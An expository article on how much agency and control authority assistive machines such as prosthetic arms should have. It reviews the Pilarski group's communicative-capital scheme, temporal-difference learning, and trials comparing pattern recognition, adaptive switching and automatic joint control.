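# Degrees of agency in a human-assistant partnership: how an assistant's autonomy changes what the human can do

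## What does it mean for a human and an assistant to share agency?

In a human-assistant partnership, a person and a machine together produce an action that serves the person's goal. The machine may be a wheelchair that steers around door frames, a car that keeps its lane, or a program that books travel. The person supplies the goal and some of the commands, and the machine supplies the rest by following a fixed rule, using what it has learned, or pursuing a goal of its own. Rehabilitation engineers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied what happens to the person as the machine does more, but they mostly use different terms. A powered prosthetic arm is a good first example because the shortage that causes the trouble is easy to count.

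### More joints than signals

*Can We Achieve Intuitive Prosthetic Elbow Control* (Merad, de Montalivet and colleagues, 2018) describes work with a 34-year-old man who had lost his left arm above the elbow in a work accident. He wore a motorised hand and wrist, and had started using a motorised elbow a couple of months earlier. He controlled all three with two muscle signals, one from what remained of his biceps and one from his triceps.

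He bent the elbow by tensing his biceps. As soon as he relaxed, control switched to the hand and wrist. Slow contractions then closed or opened the fingers, and fast ones turned the wrist. To get back to the elbow, he had to tense both muscles at once (a co-contraction), which was hard for him and also made the forearm swing rapidly out straight. So to bend the elbow slightly less, he had to let it fall open and then bend it up again from the beginning. Repositioning could add up to nine seconds to a reach that otherwise took about two. During pointing tests, he set the elbow beforehand, left it there, and leaned his whole body toward the target.

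This is conventional myoelectric control. A contracting muscle produces a small electrical signal, the electromyogram (EMG). Electrodes in the socket, the shell that holds the prosthesis on the limb, pick up the signal at the skin, and a processor turns it into commands for electric motors. *Upper limb prostheses* (Fricano, Viva and colleagues, 2026) dates the first EMG-controlled hands to 1948 and commercial production to 1957. One pair of opposed muscles gives two signals, enough to move one joint in both directions. Moving two joints at the same time takes at least four well-separated control sites, according to *The Need to Work Arm in Arm*, an article on neuroprosthetic limbs, and many people with amputations do not have four, so they switch between joints instead. The shortage of control sites is worse after a higher amputation, since losing the elbow adds a joint to control and removes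 the forearm muscles that might have driven it.

Better hands have not solved this. Some now offer up to 24 grips, yet the vast majority of people who use hands with jointed fingers still select grips through the same two signals, as *Transfer of mode switching performance* notes. Franzke, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2019), in *Users' and therapists' perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses*, interviewed 15 users and seven therapists and found that nearly all of them considered switching a major problem: slow, unreliable, mentally exhausting. Most of the users stuck to two or three functions and ignored the others. (Seven of the 15 nonetheless called themselves satisfied with conventional control, so the complaint is about switching more than about the arm.)

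One response is to let the user send more commands. Surgeons can implant electrodes, or reroute nerves to new muscles that then serve as extra control sites. Pattern recognition software gets more out of the existing muscles by learning to distinguish intended movements using signals from several electrodes. The four interviewed users who had tried it found it faster and more natural, but too unreliable for daily life.

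The other response is to leave the channel narrow and have the arm infer more. In *Temporal-Difference Learning to Assist Human Decision Making*, Edwards, Kearney and colleagues (2013) trained software to forecast, from muscle signals and joint positions, when the user of a robot arm was about to switch joints and which joint would move next. The switching forecast began to rise a fraction of a second before the person acted. They expected that a system with enough confidence in its forecasts could take over some of the switching, but they had so far demonstrated only the forecasts, and with people who had not lost a limb.

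Merad and colleagues made their participant's prosthetic elbow follow his shoulder automatically, using a model of how two able-bodied people coordinate the two joints when they point. His upper body then moved 38 mm per reach on average, down from 170 mm. But his fingertip stopped an average of 194 mm from the target, compared with 42 mm when he controlled the elbow himself. These figures are weak evidence of how well an automatic elbow could work, because he had practised for five minutes, his socket kept him from raising the arm to the high targets, and the researchers had told him not to correct his aim at the end of a reach. Still, the automatic elbow spared him from operating the joint while giving him less control over where it went.

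### Director and assistant

In *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents*, Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues (2017) call the human the director and the device the assistant. They compare the pair to a company director and a good office assistant, who learns to foresee what the director will want and so needs fewer instructions. In their account, the device may have goals of its own, such as keeping its motors from overheating, but the director's instructions can override them.

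Pilarski, Sutton and Mathewson (2015) first set out this description in a workshop paper, *Prosthetic Devices as Goal-Seeking Agents*. The 2017 technical report, from a larger group at the University of Alberta, expanded the idea and defined the two roles, "director" and "assistant". Mathewson, Parker and colleagues (2022) replaced these terms with "human" and "machine" in a journal article, *Communicative capital*. They also added some caution, noting that two partners can get in each other's way and achieve less together than the sum of what each could achieve alone.

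### Four things that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about whether an assistant should have "more autonomy" often have different quantities in mind. At least four are in play.

Pilarski and colleagues define agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals. A circuit that converts muscle signals into motor speed by a fixed formula has almost none. A controller that learns from its user has more, and one that also pursues a goal has more still. Their 2017 report builds its scale from five attributes of this kind. *Agents and Devices* (2018) instead measures degree as the probability that a system is an agent rather than a mere device. It compares how probable the system's observed behaviour would be under the goal that best explains it and under the mechanical rule from inputs to outputs that best explains it. The result also depends partly on the observer's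 prior assumptions. The two approaches can disagree. A prosthesis that has learned its user's habits has gained some agency under the first, but the second could still classify it as a device if a simple rule predicts everything it does.

Autonomy is how much the assistant decides and does without an instruction from the director. Control authority is the share of the final action that one party determines, which depends on the rule for combining the two parties' commands. Scales of automation tend to combine autonomy and control authority. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and machinery, describes the degree of automation by how control authority and decision-making are divided between human and machine. Its example is the six-level SAE scale for vehicles, from no automation to full automation. In the middle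 of that scale, the car has most of the control authority because it steers and sets its own speed, but the driver must watch continuously to notice when the car should not have that authority.

Control authority in this sense also differs from formal authority, the right to have the last word. *Meaningful human control* (2021) argues that a party's responsibility should not exceed its authority, and its authority should not exceed its ability. A person who has the final say but lacks the ability to use it is not in control. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) similarly notes that advanced automation can limit a person's influence on outcomes even where the person has full permission to act. The man with the motorised elbow faced a mild case of this mismatch between authority and ability, even without advanced automation. In his usual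 mode he commanded every movement of the elbow, but he had no way to tell it to straighten by ten degrees.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* gives the standard definition of the sense of agency as the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. *Embodied Cooperation to Promote Forgiving Interactions With Autonomous Machines* explains that psychologists distinguish the feeling of moving one's own body from the feeling of causing events beyond it. A prosthetic arm doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is a machine that has to do the work of a body part.

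People can feel more in control than they are. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 people followed a moving target with a joystick while a computer, without their knowledge, removed part of their error. Their ratings of how much control they felt rose with moderate help and began to fall only once the computer removed more than 90% of the error. For much of that range, people had less control over the cursor than they would have had without help, but felt they had at least as much.

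Agency and control authority can also vary independently, as two contrasting devices show. The first is a prosthetic arm controller that uses adaptive switching, a method described in *Joint Action is a Framework for Understanding Partnerships* (Dawson, Parker and colleagues, 2022). With a conventional arm, the user switches through the joints in a fixed order, such as hand, wrist, elbow. With adaptive switching, the controller keeps learning which joint its user tends to want in each situation and moves the most likely one to the top of the list. The user still sends the switching signal, which freezes the list until they have picked a joint and moved it. The assistant therefore learns continuously without being told to, but its only contribution to the movement is a suggestion that the user can skip. How much agency this amounts to is debatable, since Dawson and colleagues were unsure whether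 such a controller represents the goal it shares with its user. But a designer could add a goal, for instance by rewarding the controller whenever the user accepts its first suggestion, which would increase its agency without changing its authority.

A powered wheelchair with a simple automatic brake illustrates the opposite case. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the brake locks the wheels when that distance falls below half a metre. The brake has almost no agency, since it only follows this rule and has no goal or ability to learn. Yet while the wheels are locked, the joystick has no effect, so the brake has full control authority over the chair for a second or two. It also has some autonomy, because it acts without instruction, but this autonomy is narrow because braking is all it does.

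Merad's automatic elbow had a large share of authority over one joint, but it ran on a fixed model and did not adapt to the man who wore it. Its poor aim is therefore evidence against giving authority to a mechanism that fits its user badly, but we can't infer from it how an elbow that learns would perform.

### Robustness and flexibility

Whether a division of work is good depends on what the pair has to cope with, and two properties matter besides speed and accuracy on a familiar task.

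Robustness is how well the pair keeps performing when a signal is noisy, when either party makes a mistake, or when conditions change. Muscle signals, for example, can change with sweat, fatigue, a shifted electrode or a raised arm. *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces* (Hahne, Markovic and Farina, 2017) suggests that robustness depends on the user as well as the device. The study artificially disturbed the muscle signals of ten able-bodied people and one person with a below-elbow amputation. It compared sorting the signals into a fixed set of movements with mapping them continuously to commands. The disturbances hurt both methods about equally on recorded data, but a difference that software tests alone would have missed appeared when people operated the systems live and could adjust their contractions.

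Flexibility is also a property of the pair. It is the range of goals and situations they can handle together, including ones nobody planned for. If the owner of a prosthetic hand with 24 grips uses only three, the hand has three grips in practice. An assistant adds flexibility if it makes the other 21 easier to reach, and reduces it if it has learned to predict the usual three and makes the others slower to select.

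The two properties can conflict. A fixed list of joints is tedious, but the user always knows which joint comes next. Dawson and colleagues concede that a list that reorders itself is less predictable. Freezing the order when the user switches joints partly remedies this.

### Extension or displacement

Researchers have two opposed expectations about more autonomous assistants. The first is that they extend what the human can do. Pilarski and colleagues propose that making a prosthesis more autonomous can dramatically increase what the whole partnership can do, and Mathewson and colleagues expect goal-seeking devices to widen the range of "robust and flexible interaction". They reason that the user and the device can exchange only limited information. A modern prosthetic arm has more motors than its user can address and may carry sensors whose readings the user never receives. If the arm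 can anticipate what the user is about to do, each muscle contraction accomplishes more. However, both works switch rather freely between the terms "autonomy" and "agency", even though an assistant can have a lot of one and little of the other.

The second expectation is that they displace the human. Ueda and colleagues summarise a worry from human-factors research, the study of how people work with technical systems. Automation takes operators out of the control loop, and when it fails they may be unable to work out what is happening and take over again. They cite the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The dangers are smaller with a prosthetic arm, but the problem is more intimate. Pilarski and colleagues themselves list as an open concern whether people will accept a movement of their own arm that they did not directly command.

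The two expectations lead to different predictions for the man with two muscle signals. If the first is right, an arm that takes over the switching frees up some of his muscle contractions, and he starts using the arm for things he used to do with his other hand. If the second is right, he gets quicker at whatever the arm predicts well but gradually does less of everything else, and he is out of practice with the manual routine when the predictions fail. A timed test on a familiar task would show an improvement in both cases.

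## How can each party's agency be related to what the pair can achieve?

The expectation that a more autonomous assistant extends what its user can do rests on the idea that the two parties' agency can be added together. Pilarski and colleagues give each party an amount of agency, add the two amounts, and use a curve to find how well the pair could perform with that total. The amounts have no unit and the curve is mostly a sketch, but the scheme has one use, which is to make anyone who thinks more agency helps explain what it adds to, and how.

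### Five attributes and a curve

The scheme began as a ladder. Pilarski and Sutton, in *Building Communicative Capital during Human-Machine Collaboration*, a talk from 2016, drew one ladder for the director and one for the assistant, each with five rungs. The 2017 report turned the rungs into attributes that either party can have in different combinations:

- Being a mechanism: the party responds to a given input in a fixed way. A conventional myoelectric controller does only this.
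- Adapting: experience changes the party's responses in a lasting way. This can happen in set training sessions, as with pattern recognition, or during everyday use, as with adaptive switching.
- Having a goal: the party tries to improve some measure of its own situation. For a learning program the measure is often a reward, a number that it tries to make as large as possible over time.
- Modelling the other as adapting: the party expects the other to change in response to its signals, and chooses its signals accordingly. People do this when they train a pattern recogniser and make each contraction as distinct as they can.
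- Modelling the other as having a goal: the party also expects the other to be after something. Pilarski and colleagues call this a preliminary "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and aims to others.

Pilarski and colleagues define goals broadly enough to include those of simple machines. A controller that acts to keep its motors cool has a goal in their sense, although it does not deliberate. They nevertheless liken their definition of agency to the one in the Belmont Report, an American statement of ethics for research on people. That definition requires the ability to deliberate about personal goals.

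Call the director's agency D and the assistant's A. The pair's agency is then D + A, and its maximum capacity is f(D + A), where f is the capacity function. Each measure of performance has its own f. The same prosthetic arm would have one curve for everyday tasks, another for how much attention it demands, and a third for embodiment, the extent to which the wearer feels the arm as part of their body. (On some measures, such as time or the number of switches, a low figure is good, so capacity has to run the other way.)

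Maximum capacity is the best this pair could ever do on the measure, such as their fastest possible time on a task. Realized capacity is what they manage now. Only realized capacity can be observed directly, and Pilarski and colleagues concede that researchers may have to estimate maximum capacity from how well other people do.

The scheme assigns no numbers to the attributes, but a crude count of one point per attribute makes it easier to follow. A man with a conventional prosthetic arm gets three points because he responds to inputs, adapts and has a goal. His arm gets one for being a mechanism. The pair has four points in total, which the capacity function converts into a maximum capacity.

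### How a learning assistant changes the director's score

If a designer makes the arm adaptive, the arm gains a point. Its user can gain one too, because the user now has a learner to understand and teach. The pair's total then rises from 3 + 1 = 4 to 4 + 2 = 6, although the designer changed only the arm. Pilarski and colleagues draw these as two separate gains and say that they don't know how large either is. As evidence for the user's gain, they cite experiments in which users who understood the learning software tended to act in ways that helped it learn.

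The director's gain depends on the director knowing, or at least suspecting, that the assistant learns. The gain is in understanding rather than control authority, so someone whose arm switches joints by itself may understand the arm better than before while determining less of what it does. But Mathewson and colleagues note that people often expect a machine to behave like a fixed mechanism, and that keeping track of what an arm has learned while operating it can add considerably to their mental load.

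How the assistant learns also matters. Dawson and colleagues compared a fixed controller, pattern recognition and adaptive switching using a checklist of 13 hallmarks of joint action instead of a total. Joint action is psychologists' term for two people coordinating their movements to change something in the world, such as the position of a table they are carrying. For each hallmark, the researchers marked the human and the machine as showing it, possibly showing it, or not showing it.

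Pattern recognition gives users a hallmark of agency that users of the fixed controller lack, the ability to send a signal solely for coordination. When the software keeps misclassifying their intended movements, they press a button and demonstrate each movement again. Adaptive switching removes this signal because the software learns continuously, but this also lets the machine keep improving its predictions.

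Dawson and colleagues do not add up their marks. The definite marks alone give pattern recognition 13 for the human and 6 for the machine, and adaptive switching 12 and 7, so both total 19. Yet the user of pattern recognition decides when the device learns and what it learns from, while the user of adaptive switching decides neither. The total does not show this difference, which matters to anyone who cares about the director's position.

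### Communicative capital

Two parties with plenty of agency can still work together badly if they have only just met. Pilarski and colleagues think communicative capital closes the gap between the pair's realized and maximum capacity. The 2016 talk introduced the idea with the example of a puppy that does not yet know what its owner means by "outside". Both have goals and can learn, but the word can't help them keep the carpet clean until it means the same thing to both.

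The user of a conventional prosthetic arm learns to judge what the arm is doing from the sound and vibration of its motors. An adaptive controller learns to predict which joint its user will want next. The user and controller may also develop conventions, such as a particular muscle contraction that means "change grip".

An example from neurology shows how much two parties can achieve through a poor connection. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Pilarski and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed a number only to the right half of such a patient's brain, while speech depended on the left half. After some time, patients could say the number because the right half nodded the head that many times and the left half counted the nods. The speaking half seemed unaware of this, so communicative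 capital doesn't have to be deliberate.

Communicative capital develops only if at least one party adapts. With a conventional arm, the director does all the learning. Mathewson and colleagues add that each party stores its share of the capital in its own memory, so a person who gets a new controller keeps only what they learned themselves. The two works are less clear about what a new pair starts with. Mathewson and colleagues draw a new pair as having no communicative capital and no realized capacity, but they also say that designers build into fixed controllers capital that works from the first day. The second description fits better, since a conventional hand opens and closes as soon as its owner puts it on.

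Building communicative capital takes time and effort. Training a pattern recogniser takes about a minute or two, according to Dawson and colleagues. If two minutes of training saved two seconds at every change of joint (an invented figure), the user would recover the training time after 60 changes. If an electrode then shifted and spoiled the training, the user would have to repeat it. Other effort continues for as long as the pair works together, as when a person keeps exaggerating a movement so that the assistant can read it.

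Pilarski and colleagues also compare the process to compression. The sender sends a small token, such as a word or a muscle twitch, that stands for something much larger, and the receiver tries to reconstruct the rest. The reconstruction can be incomplete or wrong, and can include things the sender never meant.

They give no figures, but a prosthetic hand with 24 grips allows a rough calculation. If all 24 are equally likely, choosing one takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, the equivalent of four or five yes-or-no answers. Suppose the hand learns that its user wants one of three favourite grips 95% of the time, with the three equally likely and the other 21 sharing the remaining 5% equally. In the most efficient code, an option with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so each favourite takes about 1.7 bits and the average request takes 2.0. Each of the other 21 grips takes 8.7 bits, nearly twice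 as many as before. The pair therefore communicates much faster on average, but more slowly when the user wants an unusual grip.

Pilarski and colleagues imagine the process going furthest with an assistant that seeks reward. At first, the director's approval and disapproval are the only signals with an agreed meaning. The arm uses these rewards to learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward is likely to follow in a given situation. The estimate can draw on the director's face, posture and tone of voice, so a frown comes to count against a movement and the director doesn't have to keep delivering rewards by hand. The director then uses these reactions to teach simple commands, such as pointing or a cue to change joints. Finally, the pair combines these commands into shorthand, so that a single cue might mean "pick up the cup and keep it level".

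Researchers have tried parts of the progression, including training a muscle-controlled robot arm by reward and learning from facial expressions, but as a whole it is still a thought experiment. The first step is also awkward for someone who already has few signals available, because expressing approval requires a signal too. Pilarski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled a robot arm and rewarded it at the same time. The results suggested that the feedback could improve performance but could also give people more to think about.

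The progression also assumes that the two parties' goals match. Pilarski and colleagues argue that a party will send information only if the receiver's use of it serves the sender's own goals. When both parties want the same thing, this leads to signals that keep improving. By the same reasoning, an assistant with a separate goal, such as sparing its battery, would have no incentive to report anything that might lead the director to use it harder. The argument for more communication therefore weakens as the parties' goals diverge.

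### Is the pair more than the sum of its parts?

Pilarski and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a human director and a fixed arm would together have a greater maximum capacity than the sum of their separate capacities. Whether that is true depends on the shape of the curve, and they plotted their example on a curve they called arbitrary.

Suppose the director has three points of agency and the arm has one, so the pair has four. If capacity is the square of agency, the director and the arm have separate capacities of 9 and 1, which add up to 10, while the pair has 16. If capacity is the square root of agency, their separate capacities are about 1.73 and 1, which add up to 2.73, while the pair has only 2. If capacity is proportional to agency, the pair's capacity equals the sum. In general, for a curve that starts at zero, the pair's capacity exceeds the sum if the curve gets steeper and falls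 short of it if the curve flattens out.

Many real measures have a ceiling, so two capable partners cannot score as high together as the sum of their separate scores. For example, if a person succeeds at a task 60% of the time and a machine succeeds 50% of the time, the pair cannot succeed 110% of the time.

In other cases, beating the sum can be too easy. A prosthetic arm on a table folds no towels, so its separate capacity is zero, and the pair beats the sum if the person folds towels even slightly faster with the arm than without it. Comparing the pair with the better of the two parties alone is more informative. In the square-root example, the pair does better than either party alone (2 against 1.73) but falls short of the sum. Mathewson and colleagues use this comparison to define communicative capital, and a well-known meta-analysis of human-AI combinations also uses it.

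Neither comparison requires measuring agency. A researcher can count how many blocks the person moves alone, the machine moves alone, and the two move together. The measure must be one that can sensibly be added, such as blocks per minute rather than ratings of how much an arm feels like one's own. The researcher needs the curve only to predict what another increase in agency would do.

In 2022, Mathewson and colleagues added the caution that partners who interfere with each other can fall below the sum. They are right, but this damages the scheme more than they suggest. On a rising curve, adding an assistant always increases the pair's capacity. The pair may fall short of the sum because the curve flattens, but on such a curve it can never do worse than the director alone, however much the two interfere with each other. The diagram therefore cannot represent someone struggling with an arm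 that keeps switching to the wrong joint. To include such cases, the capacity function would have to depend on how well the two parties' actions fit together as well as on their total agency.

The sum also does not reflect how agency is divided between the two parties. A director with three points and an assistant with one have the same total as a director with one and an assistant with three, so the scheme predicts the same maximum capacity for both pairs. In the second pair, however, it is hard to see in what sense the human is still directing.

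### Does a goal always help?

Pilarski and colleagues also claimed that giving the assistant goals "strictly increases" the pair's maximum capacity, provided that the director comes to understand the assistant as goal-seeking. There is a good argument for something close to this. If the goal-seeking assistant can still do everything a plain mechanism could do, the pair keeps all its old options and gains some new ones, so its best possible performance cannot get worse.

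That argument shows only that maximum capacity never falls. For it to rise, at least one new option must be better than all the old ones, and sometimes none is. For example, a hand that already closes as fast as its motor allows will not close faster if it acquires a goal.

The assumption can fail too. An arm that protects its motors may not grip as hard as a fixed arm would. The director can override such a goal, but only with a spare signal and enough time to send it. Likewise, a list of joints that keeps reordering itself can replace a fixed list only if the user can turn the reordering off. So the claim depends on the design. A more agentic assistant does not reduce maximum capacity if it can still act as a simple mechanism whenever that would be better, and if one of the two parties can tell when that is.

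Even then, the claim concerns the pair's maximum capacity, and users may achieve less in practice. More options take longer to learn, and people may never use most of them, as with the owner of the 24-grip hand who uses only three grips. An assistant that merely adapts can also leave users short of the maximum. In *Learning to Partner* (Parker, 2024), people moving soft cups with a robotic hand crushed more of them when learning software produced the warnings than when a fixed rule did. If both parties are learning, each may also keep correcting for the other's last correction. Pilarski and colleagues themselves ask experimenters to watch for this oscillation, and for pairs that get steadily worse at working together.

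Mathewson and colleagues dropped the word "strictly" in 2022, though they still held that goal-seeking increases maximum capacity. They also made other claims more cautious, writing that a partnership "may" exceed the sum if both partners model each other and know how to use each other's abilities. They now explicitly described the progression from rewards to shorthand as hypothetical. In a new passage on limitations, they called for more work on safety, on aligning the machine's goals with the human's, and on faster learning, since people may give up on a device that seems slow to learn.

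The 2022 definition of communicative capital is worse than the 2017 one. In 2017 the term meant a set of communication resources that a pair builds up by interacting. In 2022 it meant a resource that eventually lets the pair perform better than either party could alone. By the newer definition, a person and a prosthetic arm that can predict each other's behaviour perfectly, but still do worse than the person alone, have no communicative capital. The claim that communicative capital improves performance is therefore true by definition, whereas under the 2017 definition an experiment could refute it.

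### A scale without a unit

Both versions deliberately leave the unit of agency open so that people with different definitions of agency can use the scheme. Pilarski and colleagues ask whether agency is a smooth scale or comes in blocks that one can add and remove but not measure. Counting one point per attribute is only one possibility. Modelling another party's goals might count for five times as much as adapting, or for nothing on a simple task.

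Without a unit of agency, even the shape of the curve relating agency to capacity has no meaning. Suppose three assistants have capacities of 1, 4 and 9. If their agency is scored at 1, 2 and 3, the curve gets steeper, which means increasing returns to agency. If someone else scores the same assistants at 1, 4 and 9, the curve is a straight line. Ranking assistants by agency is therefore not enough to predict whether a pair will exceed the sum of its parts.

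*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, a set of arbitrary choices that the observer has to make first. These include where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and what to count as the source of its actions.

In practice, researchers studying a prosthetic arm must decide whether to draw the agent's boundary around the controller, the whole arm, or the arm and its wearer together. If the boundary includes the wearer, there is no other party to model, and two of the five attributes no longer apply. This makes a universal scale of agency unlikely, but researchers can still choose one boundary and compare different controllers within it, which is enough for most uses of the scheme.

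A more practical worry is that researchers can make almost any result fit the scheme. They can count a rise in the pair's capacity when the assistant gains an attribute as support, and explain a fall by saying that the pair has not yet reached its higher maximum. Since nobody observes the maximum directly, they can always give this explanation unless they decide beforehand how long a pair should need to reach it.

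Pilarski and colleagues accept much of this, and in response they propose experiments in which researchers vary each party's agency in controlled steps. The researchers would measure the effect with tests that clinics already use, such as the Box and Blocks test, which counts how many small blocks a person can move over a partition in a minute.

An experimenter can vary the assistant fairly easily by switching its learning on or off, but the director is harder to control. In Parker's experiment with the cups, half of the 16 participants received warnings from a fixed rule, but even they tended to guess that the warnings came from the learning software, because they felt inconsistent. One of them deliberately crushed several cups to find out whether the warnings were changing. Under the scheme, this person was modelling the assistant as adapting, which should have added to the pair's agency.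 But the assistant was not adapting, and the extra attribute led them to lose cups. The definition of the attribute doesn't require the model to be correct, and it probably should.

Another proposal, from Pilarski and colleagues, is to reduce the director's agency, because people have so much of it that it masks the small contribution of present-day assistants. In an earlier experiment, Parker blindfolded five people and played them music, so that vibrations from the device were their only guide to where a robot arm was. The arm strained less against the walls when the vibrations were based on learned predictions than when they were triggered by contact. This is a sensible way to make a small effect visible, but a blindfolded person still adapts, has a goal, and can model the assistant. The experiment took away information, which is not among the five attributes, so it did not reduce agency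 as the scheme defines it.

The opposite approach is to simulate a far stronger assistant than anyone can build. In a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, participants believe that they are working with a machine, but a hidden person operates it. Pilarski and colleagues expect the results for prosthetic arms to resemble those for two people moving something together. Such a study could show roughly how much a stronger assistant would help, at least if the hidden operator receives only what the arm's sensors would detect. It could not show which of the five attributes is responsible, because a human operator has them all.

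Mathewson and colleagues add that eye tracking might measure communicative capital on the human side. Someone who can predict what their hand will do tends to look ahead to the next target instead of watching the hand. Eye tracking could help with the problem of the unobservable maximum by showing whether a poorly performing pair is still learning or has stopped.

Researchers could separate the assistant's gain from the director's by combining two of these ideas. Some participants would get a fixed assistant and others a learning one, and within each group the experimenter would tell half that the assistant was fixed and half that it was learning. The two halves with a learning assistant would differ only in what they were told, so a difference in their performance would show how much the director gains from knowing that the assistant is learning. The experimenter would also have to ask participants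 afterwards what they had believed.

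## What happened when prosthetic arms were allowed to learn?

The experiments behind the agency scheme are simpler than this. Most compare a learning arm with a fixed one and leave users to form their own ideas about the learning arm. Depending on the experiment, the arm uses what it learns to interpret the user's muscle signals, suggest the next joint, switch to that joint, move other joints by itself, or act to increase the user's approval. The evidence gets weaker in roughly that order, and the best of it is a randomized trial of interpreting muscle signals, done in people's homes.

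### Pattern recognition at home

*Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Outperforms Direct Control for Transhumeral Amputees* (Hargrove, Miller and colleagues, 2017) compared pattern recognition with conventional control in eight men who had lost an arm above the elbow and already knew how to use a myoelectric arm. Each took home a custom-built arm with a motorised elbow, wrist and hook or hand, and used it for at least six weeks with each controller. Half started with pattern recognition and half with conventional control.

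All the men had undergone surgery that rerouted nerves to spare parts of their arm muscles, which gave them four control sites instead of two. So even with conventional control, they could operate the elbow and the hand without switching, and typically had to switch only to turn the wrist.

Pattern recognition helped the men on tasks where it removed the need for switching. In one test, they moved three clothespins from a horizontal bar to a vertical one, which takes all three joints. After the weeks at home, they needed 90 seconds on average with pattern recognition and 137 with conventional control. They also scored higher with pattern recognition on the Southampton Hand Assessment Procedure, a test of grasping and everyday tasks, and those scores improved over the home trial only with pattern recognition. But it didn't help on the Box and Blocks test, which needs only the elbow and hand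 and so requires no switching with conventional control. The men moved 13.4 blocks with pattern recognition and 15.6 with conventional control, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seven of the eight men preferred pattern recognition, and the eighth had done worse with it on every test. But they didn't wear the arm significantly longer with it, averaging 148 hours compared with 139 for conventional control. When they left the arm off, they blamed its weight, the heat or the battery rather than the control. They also had to keep retraining the software, on average 33 times during the home trial, though one man did so only seven times and another 73 times.

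The comparison was not quite even. The men knew which controller they were using. The pattern recogniser used a grid of electrodes, while the conventional controller used four chosen sites. The men could also retrain the pattern recogniser at home, whereas their conventional settings stayed fixed. Some of the gain may therefore come from richer signals and more frequent adjustment. Two of the four researchers had a financial interest in Coapt, which sells pattern recognition controllers, although the trial used none of its products.

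For arms with more autonomy, Pilarski and colleagues rely mainly on experiments from their own group at the University of Alberta. Edwards, Sherstan, Parker and Mathewson, who led those experiments, also co-wrote the 2017 report. The people who proposed the scheme therefore chose most of the evidence for it, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### How an arm learns to predict

Several of these arms learn by the same method, temporal-difference learning. The software divides the arm's situation into states, such as "shoulder at position 12, moving left", and keeps a forecast for each one. The forecast is the total of some signal, such as the load on a motor, over the next moment or so, with later readings counting for less. Whenever the arm passes from one state to the next, the software corrects the forecast for the state it has just left:

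new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest reading + γ × forecast for next state − old forecast)

The expression in brackets is the error, the difference between the software's previous forecast and its new estimate. The step size α sets how much of the error each update corrects, and γ sets how far ahead the forecast reaches. In *Using Learned Predictions as Feedback to Improve Control and Communication*, Parker, Edwards and Pilarski (2014) used α = 0.1 and γ = 0.92 for a robot arm that learned to predict collisions. At 20 updates a second, this forecast covers about 0.6 seconds.

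Suppose such an arm passes through three positions (far, middle and near) on its way to a wall. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that moving freely puts no load on the motor, hitting the wall gives a single reading of 800, and all three forecasts start at zero.

| Forecast at each position | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 collision | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| After 2 collisions | 0 | 7 | 152 |
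| After 3 collisions | 1 | 21 | 217 |
| After very many | 677 | 736 | 800 |

On the first pass, only the near position comes just before a load, so its forecast rises by a tenth of 800, to 80. On the second pass, the arm still meets no load when it leaves the middle position, but it arrives at the near position, which now has a forecast of 80, so the middle forecast rises to 0.1 × 0.92 × 80, or about 7. The near forecast rises by a tenth of the remaining gap, to 80 + 0.1 × (800 − 80) = 152. With each collision, forecasts rise at positions further from the wall, until the software can give a warning well before contact.

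The software can also forecast signals other than motor load, such as which joint the user will move next or the elbow's future angle. If the signal is a reward, the forecast is the value function that Pilarski and colleagues want an arm to learn from its user's approval.

### Arms that suggest, switch and move

In adaptive switching, the software predicts which joint the user will want to move next and sorts its list of joints accordingly. Dawson and colleagues give the example of a user who moves the elbow until the hand is near a table. The user will probably want to grasp something next, so the software moves the hand to the top of the list. It can learn the right order for a simple task after seeing the task once, but it needs several rounds for a more varied one. Because the order changes, the arm also needs a screen or a sound to indicate which joint is active. Dawson and colleagues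 think the list could grow to five joints or more, whereas users of a fixed list rarely manage more than three.

Edwards and colleagues tested adaptive switching on a desk-mounted robot arm, with users who included a person with an amputation. Pilarski and colleagues report that the method reduced the number of switches and the time tasks took. Mathewson and colleagues chart the result using approximated data for illustration. The experiment is better evidence that the method can work than of how much time it would save someone at home.

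Edwards and colleagues (2016) then let the arm switch joints by itself once its confidence in its forecasts of the user's actions was high enough, a step they had anticipated in 2013. With this method, called autonomous switching, the user can still switch by hand if a forecast is wrong. In some parts of the task, where the forecasts were almost always right, people switched by hand less often and seemed to feel less need to watch the arm. Some anticipated the arm's switches and began moving the next joint before they heard the cue that announced the switch.

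People with long experience of adaptive prostheses benefited more from autonomous switching than newcomers did, needing fewer manual switches and fewer switches in total. The total is more informative, because an arm that switches by itself will reduce manual switching almost by definition, while each wrong guess adds a switch to undo it. Pilarski and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the experts' better understanding of how the software learns. If they are right, the experts' results are a poor guide to how much such an arm would help a new patient in the first weeks, when people decide whether to keep it. But experienced users may also be better at operating robot arms in general, and comparing them with newcomers cannot separate the two explanations.

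Sherstan and colleagues (2015) had the arm control part of the movement. The user could drive only one joint at a time. The software learned to predict the angles the joints usually had at each point in the task, and used these predictions to move the arm along with the user. Pilarski and colleagues compare this to two people carrying furniture, one of whom sees the other turn left and turns their own end to fit through the door. The arm resembles Merad's automatic elbow, except that it learns how the joints move together from its own user instead of following a fixed model of how other people move. Pilarski and colleagues explain how the method works but not how well it worked, so their account shows what such an arm could do but is not evidence of a benefit.

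### A warning before the wall

In their experiment with blindfolded users, Parker and colleagues left all control of the arm's movement to the user. Their software used what it had learned only to warn the user.

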